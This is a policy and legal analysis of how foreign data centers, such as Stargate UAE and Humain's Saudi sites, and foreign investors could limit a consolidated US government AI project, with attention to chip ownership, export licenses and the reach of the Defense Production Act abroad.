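# Data centers abroad and foreign investors as limits on a single US AI project

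## What would a single national project have to gather, and why does location matter?

Since 2024, several writers and one commission that advises the US Congress have proposed or predicted that the United States will combine the work of its leading AI companies in a single project under government direction. They usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a project would need researchers, algorithms, electricity and, above all, computing power. Consolidation here means placing the computing power of several AI companies under one such project, whether by purchase, order, merger or contract. Some of the computing power that American AI companies use or plan to use is outside the United States, including data centers being built in the United Arab Emirates and other countries. Foreign investors, including Gulf state funds and the Japanese group SoftBank,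 also own parts of the companies and of their US data centers. Whether foreign sites or owners would hinder the project depends on what it needs to obtain.

### Compute, its units and its four parties

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Frontier compute is the stock of specialised AI chips that the leading American AI companies use to train, test and run their most capable models. It includes only chips that are installed and powered.

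Computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents or in IT power. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak performance of one H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, so a newer chip with twice the peak performance counts as two. IT power is the electrical capacity available to a data center's computers, in megawatts or gigawatts, excluding cooling and other overhead. A site that draws 1.3 gigawatts from the grid might have 1 gigawatt of IT power, and press reports of a "gigawatt campus" can refer to either total power or IT power.

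H100-equivalents and gigawatts do not convert at a fixed rate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a 2030 training run with ten thousand times the computation of GPT-4, and estimates that it would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts. Ten million actual H100s, at about 700 watts each, would draw 7 gigawatts for the chips alone. The paper's figures are consistent only if later chips do more computation per watt.

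Distance matters for technical as well as legal reasons. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so companies prefer to keep them on one site or on sites with very fast links. Distance matters much less when running a finished model for users. A data center in the Persian Gulf region is therefore poorly suited to sharing a training run with one in Texas, though a big enough one could train a model by itself.

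Often no single company controls what people call "OpenAI's data centers." The parties involved are a chip owner, an operator who runs the facility or cloud service, a user whose models run there, and a host state. In 2025 OpenAI announced that one gigawatt of a large campus in Abu Dhabi would host Stargate UAE, the first foreign site of its infrastructure venture, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. The host state is the UAE and the intended user is OpenAI. G42, a state-linked Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the campus.

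Suppose G42 keeps ownership of the chips and hires an American cloud company to run them. The UAE can send police to the site or cut the power. G42 can sell the chips or refuse to. The cloud company decides hour by hour which jobs run, and OpenAI has its models and a contract for computing time. An order from Washington would directly bind only the cloud company and OpenAI. Such plans also change. OpenAI has since pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, and the Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly dropped the Stargate name for its first phase.

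### What each form of consolidation requires

| Form | How it works | What the project needs |
|---|---|---|
| Government ownership | The state buys or seizes the companies, or only their data centers | Title to the chips, plus physical possession or an operator who obeys |
| Compelled allocation | The president orders chip owners and cloud companies to serve one chosen company first, or to sell to it | The right to schedule work on the chips; possession as well if the order is to sell |
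| Merger | The companies combine, or form a joint venture, and bring their machines and leases with them | Whatever rights each company already had |
| Pooling by contract | The companies stay separate and commit part of their capacity to the project for pay | The right to schedule work for the agreed hours |

How much control over compute the state gains through ownership depends on what it buys. If it buys an AI company that rents its chips, it gets the company's leases, not title to the chips. Pooling by contract requires much less than a purchase and may provide nearly as much compute for as long as the contract runs.

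A still weaker power, the ability to stop anyone else from using the chips, might be enough for some purposes. A government worried mainly about a race between companies only needs the data centers outside its project not to train rival models. An American company can stop running its own models at a foreign site without anyone's permission. But the chips stay there and someone else can use them, so shutting out a commercial rival this way might leave a foreign government with a large idle cluster.

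### Machines abroad in the main proposals

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the well-known proposal most concerned with location. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across cognitive work. He pictures a joint venture of the big cloud companies, the AI companies and the government, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and doesn't think literal nationalization is necessary. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would pay trillions for chips and power. He wants the project to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips on which most AI runs) and wants the new clusters built in the United States.

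In an earlier chapter, Aschenbrenner warns about data centers in the Middle East. He argues that a government with physical access to a data center could steal the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and perhaps pass them to China. It could also seize the building and run the models itself once the race intensified, or just threaten to do these things. He compares chip factories abroad to uranium deposits abroad, and an AGI data center abroad to building and storing the bombs themselves in another country. He makes an exception for close democratic allies, so his concern depends more on the kind of government hosting the data center than on whether it is outside the United States.

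This argument is about where to build, and it is of little help once a site exists. "Every GPU" would presumably include those in Abu Dhabi, but he does not explain how the project would obtain them. He warns that foreign money draws clusters to the Gulf, but in that warning he does not discuss what a foreign shareholder with a vote or a legal claim could do. However, most of the machines in his project do not exist yet. If Congress paid for a trillion-dollar cluster at home, the chips already abroad would matter less with each year of building.

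*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies more on machines that companies already have. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In one branch, the president invokes the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. He uses it to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and "sell most of their compute to OpenBrain", as a commenter quotes the scenario in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*.

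The president in that sentence targets companies because they are American, regardless of where their machines are or who owns their shares. Real companies in that position would lease some of their capacity, possibly abroad, and they couldn't sell what they only rent. But a president who wanted only "most" of the rivals' compute could get it without the foreign part if that part was small.

The official recommendation is vaguer. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security side of relations with China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and acquire it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) quotes the line in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a project, cites the recommendation as part of growing demand for government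 involvement. The quoted line states a goal but doesn't mention foreign sites or foreign owners.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralization is likely or wise, and asks how to make it safer if it happens. In a footnote on compute, she suggests that the government could use the DPA to make companies accept contracts and to control the distribution of what the project needs. By monopolizing compute, it might then impose a de facto ban on frontier training outside the project without nationalizing any company. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without Congress or the courts. The footnote does not discuss foreign owners or compute abroad. Leaving out compute abroad is a real gap in the case for a ban, because the government may be able to deny a rival chips in Virginia, but a rival with a gigawatt of capacity overseas could still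 train there.

Two other papers come closer to addressing the problem. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a national project is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer an internationally agreed halt. Their research questions for a national project include how it could bring in other AI projects, "domestic and international", but they don't answer this. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies run frontier training together from the start, in a public-private partnership at heavily secured facilities. Access to scarce chips would give countries a reason to join. Under this plan, a data center in an allied country would be an asset, though it is unclear whether the Emirates would count as an ally.

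### The case for control by degrees

A single national project may never happen. A rival view, known as "soft nationalization", holds that full consolidation is unlikely and that the US government will instead increase its control over the AI companies step by step.

Microsoft, Google and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have tied AI closely to the rest of their business, so a government takeover would be enormously expensive and would meet resistance in the courts and in Congress. American officials also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI and would hesitate to end that competition. They could get most of what they want through less drastic measures. They could start with contracts, security rules and reporting requirements, then move on to approval of large training runs or a seat on the board, and keep outright ownership as a last resort.

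*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds an argument from the history of weapons. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain governments control directly. Most military technology draws on an open industrial base and adds secret knowledge in the last few steps of production. Whether the government needs to run the data centers depends on how much extra work it takes to turn a model's raw output into a militarily useful result. If it takes a lot, the output is more like electricity than a bomb, and the government does not need to run them.

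The two camps' positions are closer than their labels suggest. *Introducing AI 2027*, an account by one of the co-authors of *AI 2027*, describes the government in that scenario as pushing the companies into something like the position of defense contractors without fully nationalizing them. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing suggests a similar arrangement.

A stronger objection is that coercion would damage the company the government seized. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), jhallard, who has a few years' experience on the technical side of a leading AI company, argues that pressure from Washington would drive away key researchers and frighten investors. The government could end up controlling a company that had fallen behind, while talent and capital moved offshore. Over a longer period, jhallard thinks the government is more likely to wait until AI has automated much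 of the research and the company depends on fewer people who could quit. Chips are an exception, because a competing company could use more of them immediately. The government could also redirect existing capacity to new work within weeks, while new chip orders take months or years. So even a skeptic of nationalization treats compute as the part of an AI company that the government could take by force and use.

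Events so far favor the gradualists. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by 21 May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not invoked the DPA for any such project. Dubach calls this finding provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 and beyond. The government has taken smaller steps. According to jhallard, in February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the DPA to change Anthropic's terms of service and then designated the company a supply chain risk. President Trump has signed an order setting up voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early government access to them, and senior officials have reportedly discussed taking equity stakes in major AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

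If US government control grows gradually, location matters little at first. A reporting duty or a veto over training runs applies to the American company and requires nothing from the host state. A claim on half of a site's running hours requires the operator's cooperation. Location becomes decisive when the government wants the machines themselves or wants to be certain that nobody else can use them.

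### Foreign soil and foreign money

Data centers abroad are one of two things that could therefore limit a consolidation. As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which may be why several of these proposals ignore the rest. When a cluster is abroad, another government controls physical access and the power supply, and the site is exposed to the dangers of its region. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* warns that looser American export rules for the UAE will encourage building within easy range of drones and missiles.

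Foreign investors can also limit a single project through the money they put into companies and machines on American soil. SemiAnalysis's *AI Arrives in the Middle East* argued that the projects of 2025 and 2026 were too large for even the biggest cloud companies to fund alone, and that Gulf investors could supply capital more cheaply than the American companies could raise it. A fund in Abu Dhabi that owns shares in a San Francisco company may have a vote, a contractual veto or a claim to compensation, and it can decline to fund the next data center, but it cannot switch off an existing one in Texas. Machines abroad could reduce the amount of compute a project gathers, while foreign capital at home mainly affects the project's cost and speed. Abu Dhabi is both a host and an investor, and could use either position to bargain over the other.

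## Which data centers abroad serve American AI companies, and who controls them?

Of the foreign sites, the one in Abu Dhabi would probably matter most to a consolidation. On 15 May 2025 President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the president of the UAE, attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt "UAE-US AI Campus" covering 10 square miles. G42 would build it and several American companies would help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, would serve users from it within 3,200 kilometres, where nearly half the world's population lives. This involves running finished models, but the plan doesn't rule out training models there.

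The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in exchange for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

### The Abu Dhabi cluster and the companies behind it

Press reports often confuse the figures for different parts of the project. The whole campus is meant to reach five gigawatts. *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which OpenAI published a week later, announced a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. The partners promised 200 megawatts for 2026. They were still negotiating the rest of the campus when Maccioni covered the project for Reuters. By September 2026, people familiar with the plans expected the later buildings to be at several sites around the country.

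The best public estimates of the cluster's computing power come from *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI sites through satellite images and company disclosures. Epoch AI projects 200 MW of IT power and 253,000 H100 equivalents for December 2026, then 1 GW and about 2 million H100 equivalents for January 2028. Computing capacity would grow about eightfold while power grows fivefold, because Epoch AI assumes that the later buildings will hold newer and more efficient chips.

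G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls the company, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, also backs the company. G42, the likely owner of the chips, is formally separate from the state that hosts them, but it would be unwise to count on the two to act separately in a dispute with the US government.

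Khazna, G42's colocation arm, rents out buildings, power and cooling to customers who may bring their own chips. It is the developer of Stargate UAE, as Kamel reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Core42, G42's cloud business, runs chips itself, both in the UAE and abroad. SemiAnalysis found it operating GPUs in American and African server rooms, with sites planned in France and Italy.

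The partners divided the remaining work among American and Japanese companies. According to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*, OpenAI and Oracle, an American cloud company, would operate the facility, Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, Cisco would provide networking and security, and SoftBank would be a "strategic partner". "Operate" is ambiguous, since Oracle's staff could run the cloud software while Khazna's staff control access to the building and manage the power and cooling, a common split in colocation.

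The chips' owner is less certain than their user. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user without qualification, but G42 only as the "likely" owner. It also notes that reported export arrangements would let "G42 and/or Oracle" buy the chips. If G42 owns them, as seems more likely, a company close to the Emirati leadership has title to the machines, and the American companies have contracts to operate and use them. If Oracle owns them, the owner, operator and user would all be American, though the building would still be Emirati.

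### Is the first 200 megawatts running?

The site was apparently not yet operating in early December 2026. When Epoch AI last updated its profile, on 18 November, it put current capacity at zero. It projected that the first two buildings would be in operation on 1 December, but its newest satellite image of the site was a year old by then. That image showed two partly constructed buildings and no clear sign of work on any others.

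Epoch AI estimated the December date by comparing the site with a similar data center in Ajman, another of the seven emirates. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman, but they were going up faster. The Ajman project had slipped by more than a year and was due in December 2026. The comparison is a reasonable way to fill a gap in the evidence, but the estimate is weak because it relies on a single delayed project.

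Official dates have moved too. In December 2025 Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, told a conference that the first phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By June the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). G42 told Reuters in September that work was progressing as planned. In late October the opening was still only expected, according to EconoTimes's *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), and in mid-November a press release in IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described the first phase as "supposed to be live this year". A delay of a few months is unremarkable for a project of this kind, particularly in a year when Iran attacked data centers in the same country.

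The site may open with less than 200 MW of working chips, because operators can declare a data center open once the first racks are running, then fill the halls over the following months.

However, OpenAI already runs models in the UAE. In August 2026 it began offering some business and university customers a guarantee that its models would process their data only on GPUs inside the country, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. In November, Abu Dhabi's government was using the same local service in a pilot that checks food-import applications against its rules, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. OpenAI has not named the data center. Epoch AI's count for Stargate UAE is still zero, so the service probably runs on machines that Microsoft or G42 already had there.

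At its launch, the service offered only GPT-5.2, an older model. OpenAI therefore appears to use little Emirati compute at present, and losing it in a consolidation would make very little difference. Abu Dhabi matters because of what the partners plan to install by 2028.

### How many chips may go to the Gulf, and on what terms?

AI data centers need advanced chips, and a company needs an American export license to send them to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In May 2025 the press reported a preliminary understanding under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country. The figure of 100,000 chips a year in Epoch AI's profile matches G42's share. If that split holds, American companies would own most of the advanced chips in the UAE, even though G42 owned the ones at the best-known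 site.

Actual permission came more slowly and covered fewer chips. The Commerce Department was slow to approve exports to G42 even after the deal, according to Fortune (2025). It cleared sales to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Al Mubarak compared the change to going from 5 km an hour to about 250, since the UAE then had only a "couple of thousand" chips.

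But 35,000 chips would not fill the first phase of Stargate UAE, for which the partners plan about 100,000 GB300s and 200 MW. A system of 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts, according to an estimate by the research firm TrendForce reported by IT Business Net, so 35,000 chips would use about 68 MW. Their computing capacity would be about 89,000 H100e, about a third of what Epoch AI projects for the first phase. The other two-thirds would require further approvals for G42 or chips that an American partner such as Oracle brings in under its own license.

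The full gigawatt would strain even the reported annual allowance. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, needs about 3.3 kilowatts per chip, based on the plans for a Saudi project in EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). If the last 800 MW in Abu Dhabi used only those chips, it would hold about 240,000 of them, bringing the site's total to 340,000. That is more than three years' worth of G42's share, and Epoch AI's date of January 2028 is less than three years after the deal. This rough estimate suggests that the project's pace depends as much on US government decisions as on construction.

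Microsoft has its own licenses. In November 2025 it disclosed that it had already brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, into the UAE, and that the US government had cleared the equivalent of 60,400 more. (Al Mubarak's "couple of thousand" can't have included these, so he presumably meant only the newest chips or only G42's.) An A100 has about a third of the performance of an H100 on the calculations common in AI training, so Microsoft's total would be perhaps 26,000 H100e, a tenth of the planned first phase of Stargate UAE. Unlike the chips planned for that phase, some of Microsoft's have been working for years.

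The public knows little about the conditions attached to the G42 and Humain licenses. The Commerce Department requires both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and has promised to monitor them, but its statement gives no details. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish the requirements. The May 2025 announcement is slightly more specific about the campus. It reserves the computing capacity for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and commits the UAE to prevent chips from being diverted to buyers Washington has not approved. It also promises joint work on know-your-customer rules, which require cloud providers to establish who is renting their machines.

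An older agreement between Microsoft and G42 was a model for this approach. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and take a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding commitment on the secure and responsible use of AI that they negotiated in consultation with the US and UAE governments. G42 had by then promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The deal gave Washington a private company that could monitor G42 from its board and help enforce these commitments. Microsoft had its own reasons to do so because it was both an investor in G42 and its largest customer.

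This kind of arrangement does more to protect against leaks to China than to help consolidate AI development into a single US project. Its terms cover who may use the chips and how safely. None of the published terms requires G42 to give machines or computing time to a US government project.

### Saudi Arabia: large plans, little installed

Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and the oil company Aramco has a 49 percent stake, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain has announced more capacity than G42 but appears to have installed less for American AI companies.

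In May 2025 Nvidia and Humain announced a plan for up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. Six months later HUMAIN (2025) expanded the plan to as many as 600,000 Nvidia GPUs within three years, at sites in Saudi Arabia and the United States. It named xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, among its partners. Humain also had a $10 billion agreement with AMD, Nvidia's main rival, for 500 MW of computing based on AMD's chips. On the day it announced the 600,000 GPUs, Humain received its license for the equivalent of 35,000 chips.

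The figures from 2026 are much smaller. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Humain expected data centers in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company was still inviting bids for a contract worth about $1 billion to build a 100 MW facility in Riyadh. This may not be the same Riyadh building, but the tender suggests that Humain has little spare capacity. Humain has a working Nvidia-based cloud, which Middle East AI News's *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* described as a small operational part of a far larger commitment.

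Two loans from November 2026 suggest that Humain is planning for far more computing capacity than it is buying. A state infrastructure fund agreed to lend the company up to $293 million for GPUs with a load of about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could support 1 GW, about 40 times that load.

The clearest case of capacity meant for Americans is an expansion of up to 84 MW that Humain announced in October 2026. It would start with 14 MW of current Nvidia chips and add 70 MW of Vera Rubin chips in 2027. Of those 70 MW, 50 MW would go to an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. The target date is June 2027, and the project still depends on final agreements. Humain would keep the other 20 MW for its own cloud.

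Even this modest plan may need a new license. The existing one allows chips "equivalent" to 35,000 GB300s, which suggests that the Commerce Department counts performance rather than the number of chips. If Humain's Vera Rubin systems performed as well per megawatt as the later chips that Epoch AI expects in Abu Dhabi, 70 MW of them would amount to about 155,000 H100e, compared with the roughly 89,000 that the license covers.

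The larger American partnerships are harder to assess. xAI and Humain announced a data center of about 500 MW in November 2025, but Humain's construction and financing news from the autumn of 2026 concerns much less computing. AWS, the other big partner, and Humain planned to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 AI chips, including some of Amazon's own Trainium chips, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025). That phrase covers both companies, so it is unclear which would own which chips. Amazon has mostly kept its Trainium chips and rented out time on them, so it might own those and manage Nvidia chips that belong to Humain.

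Other Saudi projects have no confirmed American user. Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi developer, have started on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has signed a preliminary agreement for half of that, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Nebius rents computing power to American companies, among others, so an American AI company could end up renting from a Dutch company that itself rents from a Saudi landlord. In September 2026 a contractor also won the infrastructure work for a 6 GW Humain campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026), but a contract for roads and cables gives little indication of who will use the chips or whether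 they will arrive.

### Local users in the Gulf

A count of AI chips in the Gulf would overstate how much computing power American AI companies have there. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes one Abu Dhabi company's deployment of chips for sovereign AI. Sovereign AI is AI that a country runs on its own soil for its own purposes. Nvidia is an American company, but these chips are not part of the frontier compute that a consolidation would try to gather. Neither is most of the cloud computing that Humain sells to Saudi ministries and banks.

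A data center's location is an imperfect guide to who uses it. In 2025, only about 1 percent of Humain's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia, according to Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*. The company had users in more than 130 countries.

American officials worry most about possible Chinese use of the data centers. Saudi Arabia has defense technology agreements with China, and Aramco has spoken openly about using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. But running a Chinese model on American chips in Riyadh is different from renting those chips to a Chinese company, and the license conditions are presumably meant mainly to restrict such rentals.

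### Europe, Asia and Canada

Outside the Gulf, American AI companies mostly rely on data centers in allied countries. The plans below are as the companies announced them. OpenAI has pulled back from some Stargate sites, so the Norwegian and British figures in particular do not describe capacity it has today.

In Norway, the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced a 230 MW site near Narvik in July 2025. Their joint venture would own the site, which was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and OpenAI as its first customer. Two months later, Microsoft signed a $6.2 billion contract for capacity at Narvik. If one American tenant hesitates, another may take the space. OpenAI's much smaller British plan, also with Nscale, would have started with up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and might have grown to 31,000.

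In India, Google announced a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, with the Indian companies AdaniConneX and Airtel as partners. Google would presumably own and run the chips itself. OpenAI instead agreed in early 2026 to become a customer of Tata Consultancy Services' new data center business, starting at 100 MW.

In South Korea, AWS and the SK Group are building a site of about 100 MW in Ulsan, and OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with SK and Samsung in October 2025 to explore data centers in the country. The much larger total of 260,000 Nvidia chips reported in Korean news is for the Korean government and Korean companies, which are buying them for their own use. In Japan, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle have all promised billions of dollars for cloud regions, while SoftBank is converting a former Sharp television-panel factory near Osaka into its own AI data center.

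The nationality of a data center's operator reveals little about who uses it, as examples in Canada and Malaysia show. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, runs chips in Ontario for Cohere, a Canadian AI company. In the Malaysian state of Johor, one of the fastest-growing data center markets in Asia, American cloud companies have their own sites, but Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also rent large amounts of AI capacity from local and international operators. A figure for "AI compute in Malaysia" therefore includes some machines that an American project might want to use and others that it would mainly want to keep out of someone else's hands.

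### Who controls what

For a project that wants to gather compute, the sites fall into three patterns.

Where an American company owns and operates the chips, the host state controls only the site and its power supply. This is true of Amazon's cloud data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, although they are general-purpose sites and probably hold little frontier compute. It is also true of Microsoft's licensed chips in the UAE, even where Khazna owns the building.

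Stargate UAE probably has a foreign owner and an American operator. A national project could get computing time from the site through the operator for as long as G42 tolerated it, but it could not get the chips themselves.

An American company that is only a tenant has the weakest position, because it can only leave or ask to pay for more capacity. Humain's 50 MW for its unnamed American customer and the Narvik site both seem to be examples, though Narvik's owner is at least a company from a NATO country.

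The boundaries between these roles are not firm. A lease can give a tenant nearly complete control of a cluster for years, and an "operator" may only manage software under the owner's supervision. Where the companies have not published their roles, the table lists the most likely ones.

| Pattern of control | Site | Chip owner | Operator | American user | Capacity and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
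| American owner and operator | AWS data centers, UAE and Bahrain | AWS | AWS | AWS and its cloud customers | AI capacity unknown; service still disrupted in September 2026 after Iranian attacks |
| American owner and operator | Microsoft's AI chips, UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft and its cloud customers | Partly running; licenses for about 81,900 A100-equivalents by late 2025 |
| American owner and operator | Google hub, Visakhapatnam, India | Google (likely) | Google (likely) | Google | Gigawatt-scale plan from October 2025 |
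| Foreign owner, American operator | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 (likely) | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI | 0 MW on 18 November 2026; 200 MW projected for December 2026 and 1 GW for January 2028 |
| Foreign owner, American operator | Humain–AWS site, Saudi Arabia | Humain, perhaps with AWS | AWS with Humain | AWS and its cloud customers | Up to 150,000 chips planned in November 2025 |
| Foreign owner and operator, American tenant | Humain expansion, Saudi Arabia | Humain (likely) | Humain (likely) | Unnamed American customer | 50 MW planned for June 2027, subject to final agreements |
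| Foreign owner and operator, American tenant | Narvik, Norway | Nscale–Aker venture | Nscale | Microsoft; OpenAI in the original plan | 230 MW planned in July 2025 |
| Foreign owner and operator, American tenant | Tata Consultancy Services, India | Tata or a partner (likely) | Tata (likely) | OpenAI | 100 MW planned in early 2026 |

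## How far do American legal powers reach over a data center abroad?

An American company is the owner, operator or tenant of almost every foreign site that a consolidation might include. US law can bind that company even when its machines are abroad. The law has much less power over the other parties, such as G42, and Congress designed most of the powers a president might use for property inside the United States.

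### Authority over places and authority over companies

International law lets a state claim authority on several grounds, including territorial jurisdiction over what is located or happens on its territory and nationality jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies, wherever they act. A data center in Abu Dhabi is under the UAE's territorial jurisdiction, while an American company that runs it is under US nationality jurisdiction. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) calls such operators "jurisdictional hooks" because they give a government a legal claim over a building otherwise outside its authority. An operator could keep records of who uses the chips, check an AI company's promises about its computing use, or refuse service to a customer that breaks the rules.

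As Richardson and colleagues point out, several governments can have legal claims on one data center, and whether a claim gives any of them control depends on that government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

States have far more freedom to make rules for their nationals abroad than to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it. Congress can pass a law telling Microsoft what to do in Norway, and a court in Seattle can fine Microsoft for disobeying. But US marshals cannot enter a Microsoft data center there unless the Norwegian government agrees. Washington has to enforce its orders through what the company has in the United States, such as executives, bank accounts and government contracts.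 This gives it strong leverage over Microsoft but much less over a company with few American assets.

Host states can give up some of this protection by treaty, as Luxembourg did in 2017 when it agreed to treat an Estonian government data center on its soil much like an embassy. No published agreement gives the United States a comparable status at the Abu Dhabi campus.

A company's nationality usually depends on where it is incorporated, so a subsidiary that Microsoft registers in Oslo is Norwegian, although Microsoft is American. The US government can order an American parent company to instruct its foreign subsidiary. It has sometimes claimed authority over foreign subsidiaries directly, which has caused serious conflicts with allies.

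### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the power that writers on consolidation mention most. Section 101 of the law, printed as amended in U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), lets the president require "any person he finds to be capable" of filling a defense order to accept it and put it ahead of other work. The law's other main tool is the allocation order. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, such an order can set capacity aside for future defense orders, direct a company to do or stop doing something, or limit how much of a material it may use. An order to run only the project's jobs would be of the second kind.

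The U.S. Code's *§ 4552. Definitions* defines "person" and "facilities" broadly. A "person" includes any corporation, with no mention of nationality or location. "Facilities" are buildings of every type except farms, places of worship and private homes, along with services relating to the use of those buildings. A data center fits this definition, which does not exclude buildings abroad, such as a data center in Abu Dhabi.

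The rest of the law suggests a domestic focus. Its opening findings concern the "domestic industrial base", which the definitions limit to businesses that do substantially all of the relevant work in the United States or Canada. (Since 2023, British and Australian businesses have also counted for some of the law's financial aid.) This definition doesn't directly restrict the power to give orders, but a court could treat it as evidence of what Congress meant to cover. The law also mentions foreign nations, but in connection with American help for them. The Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) counts military and infrastructure assistance to other countries as part of "national defense", which lets the government speed up an American factory's deliveries to an ally.

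*Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), a set of answers for companies from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that the regulation binds everyone physically in the United States, whoever owns them, and has no legal authority abroad. The department administers the system for most industrial goods. A Japanese-owned data center in Texas must therefore obey, while an American company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi need not. The subsidiary may choose to cooperate, but it would do so without the law's protection against damages claims. If a customer sued because its work was delayed to fill a defense order, the data center in Texas would have a defense under that law and the subsidiary would not.

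American courts would probably agree with the department. They presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In 1991 the Supreme Court applied this rule to an American citizen working in Saudi Arabia for an American oil company, and held that the federal ban on job discrimination did not cover him there. Within months, Congress amended the law to protect Americans working abroad for American-controlled employers, except where compliance would violate the host country's law. Congress could extend the DPA in the same way, and might well do so if it were willing to create a national AI project. Such an amendment would remove any doubt about the parent company's duty, but US officials still couldn't enforce the order inside the UAE.

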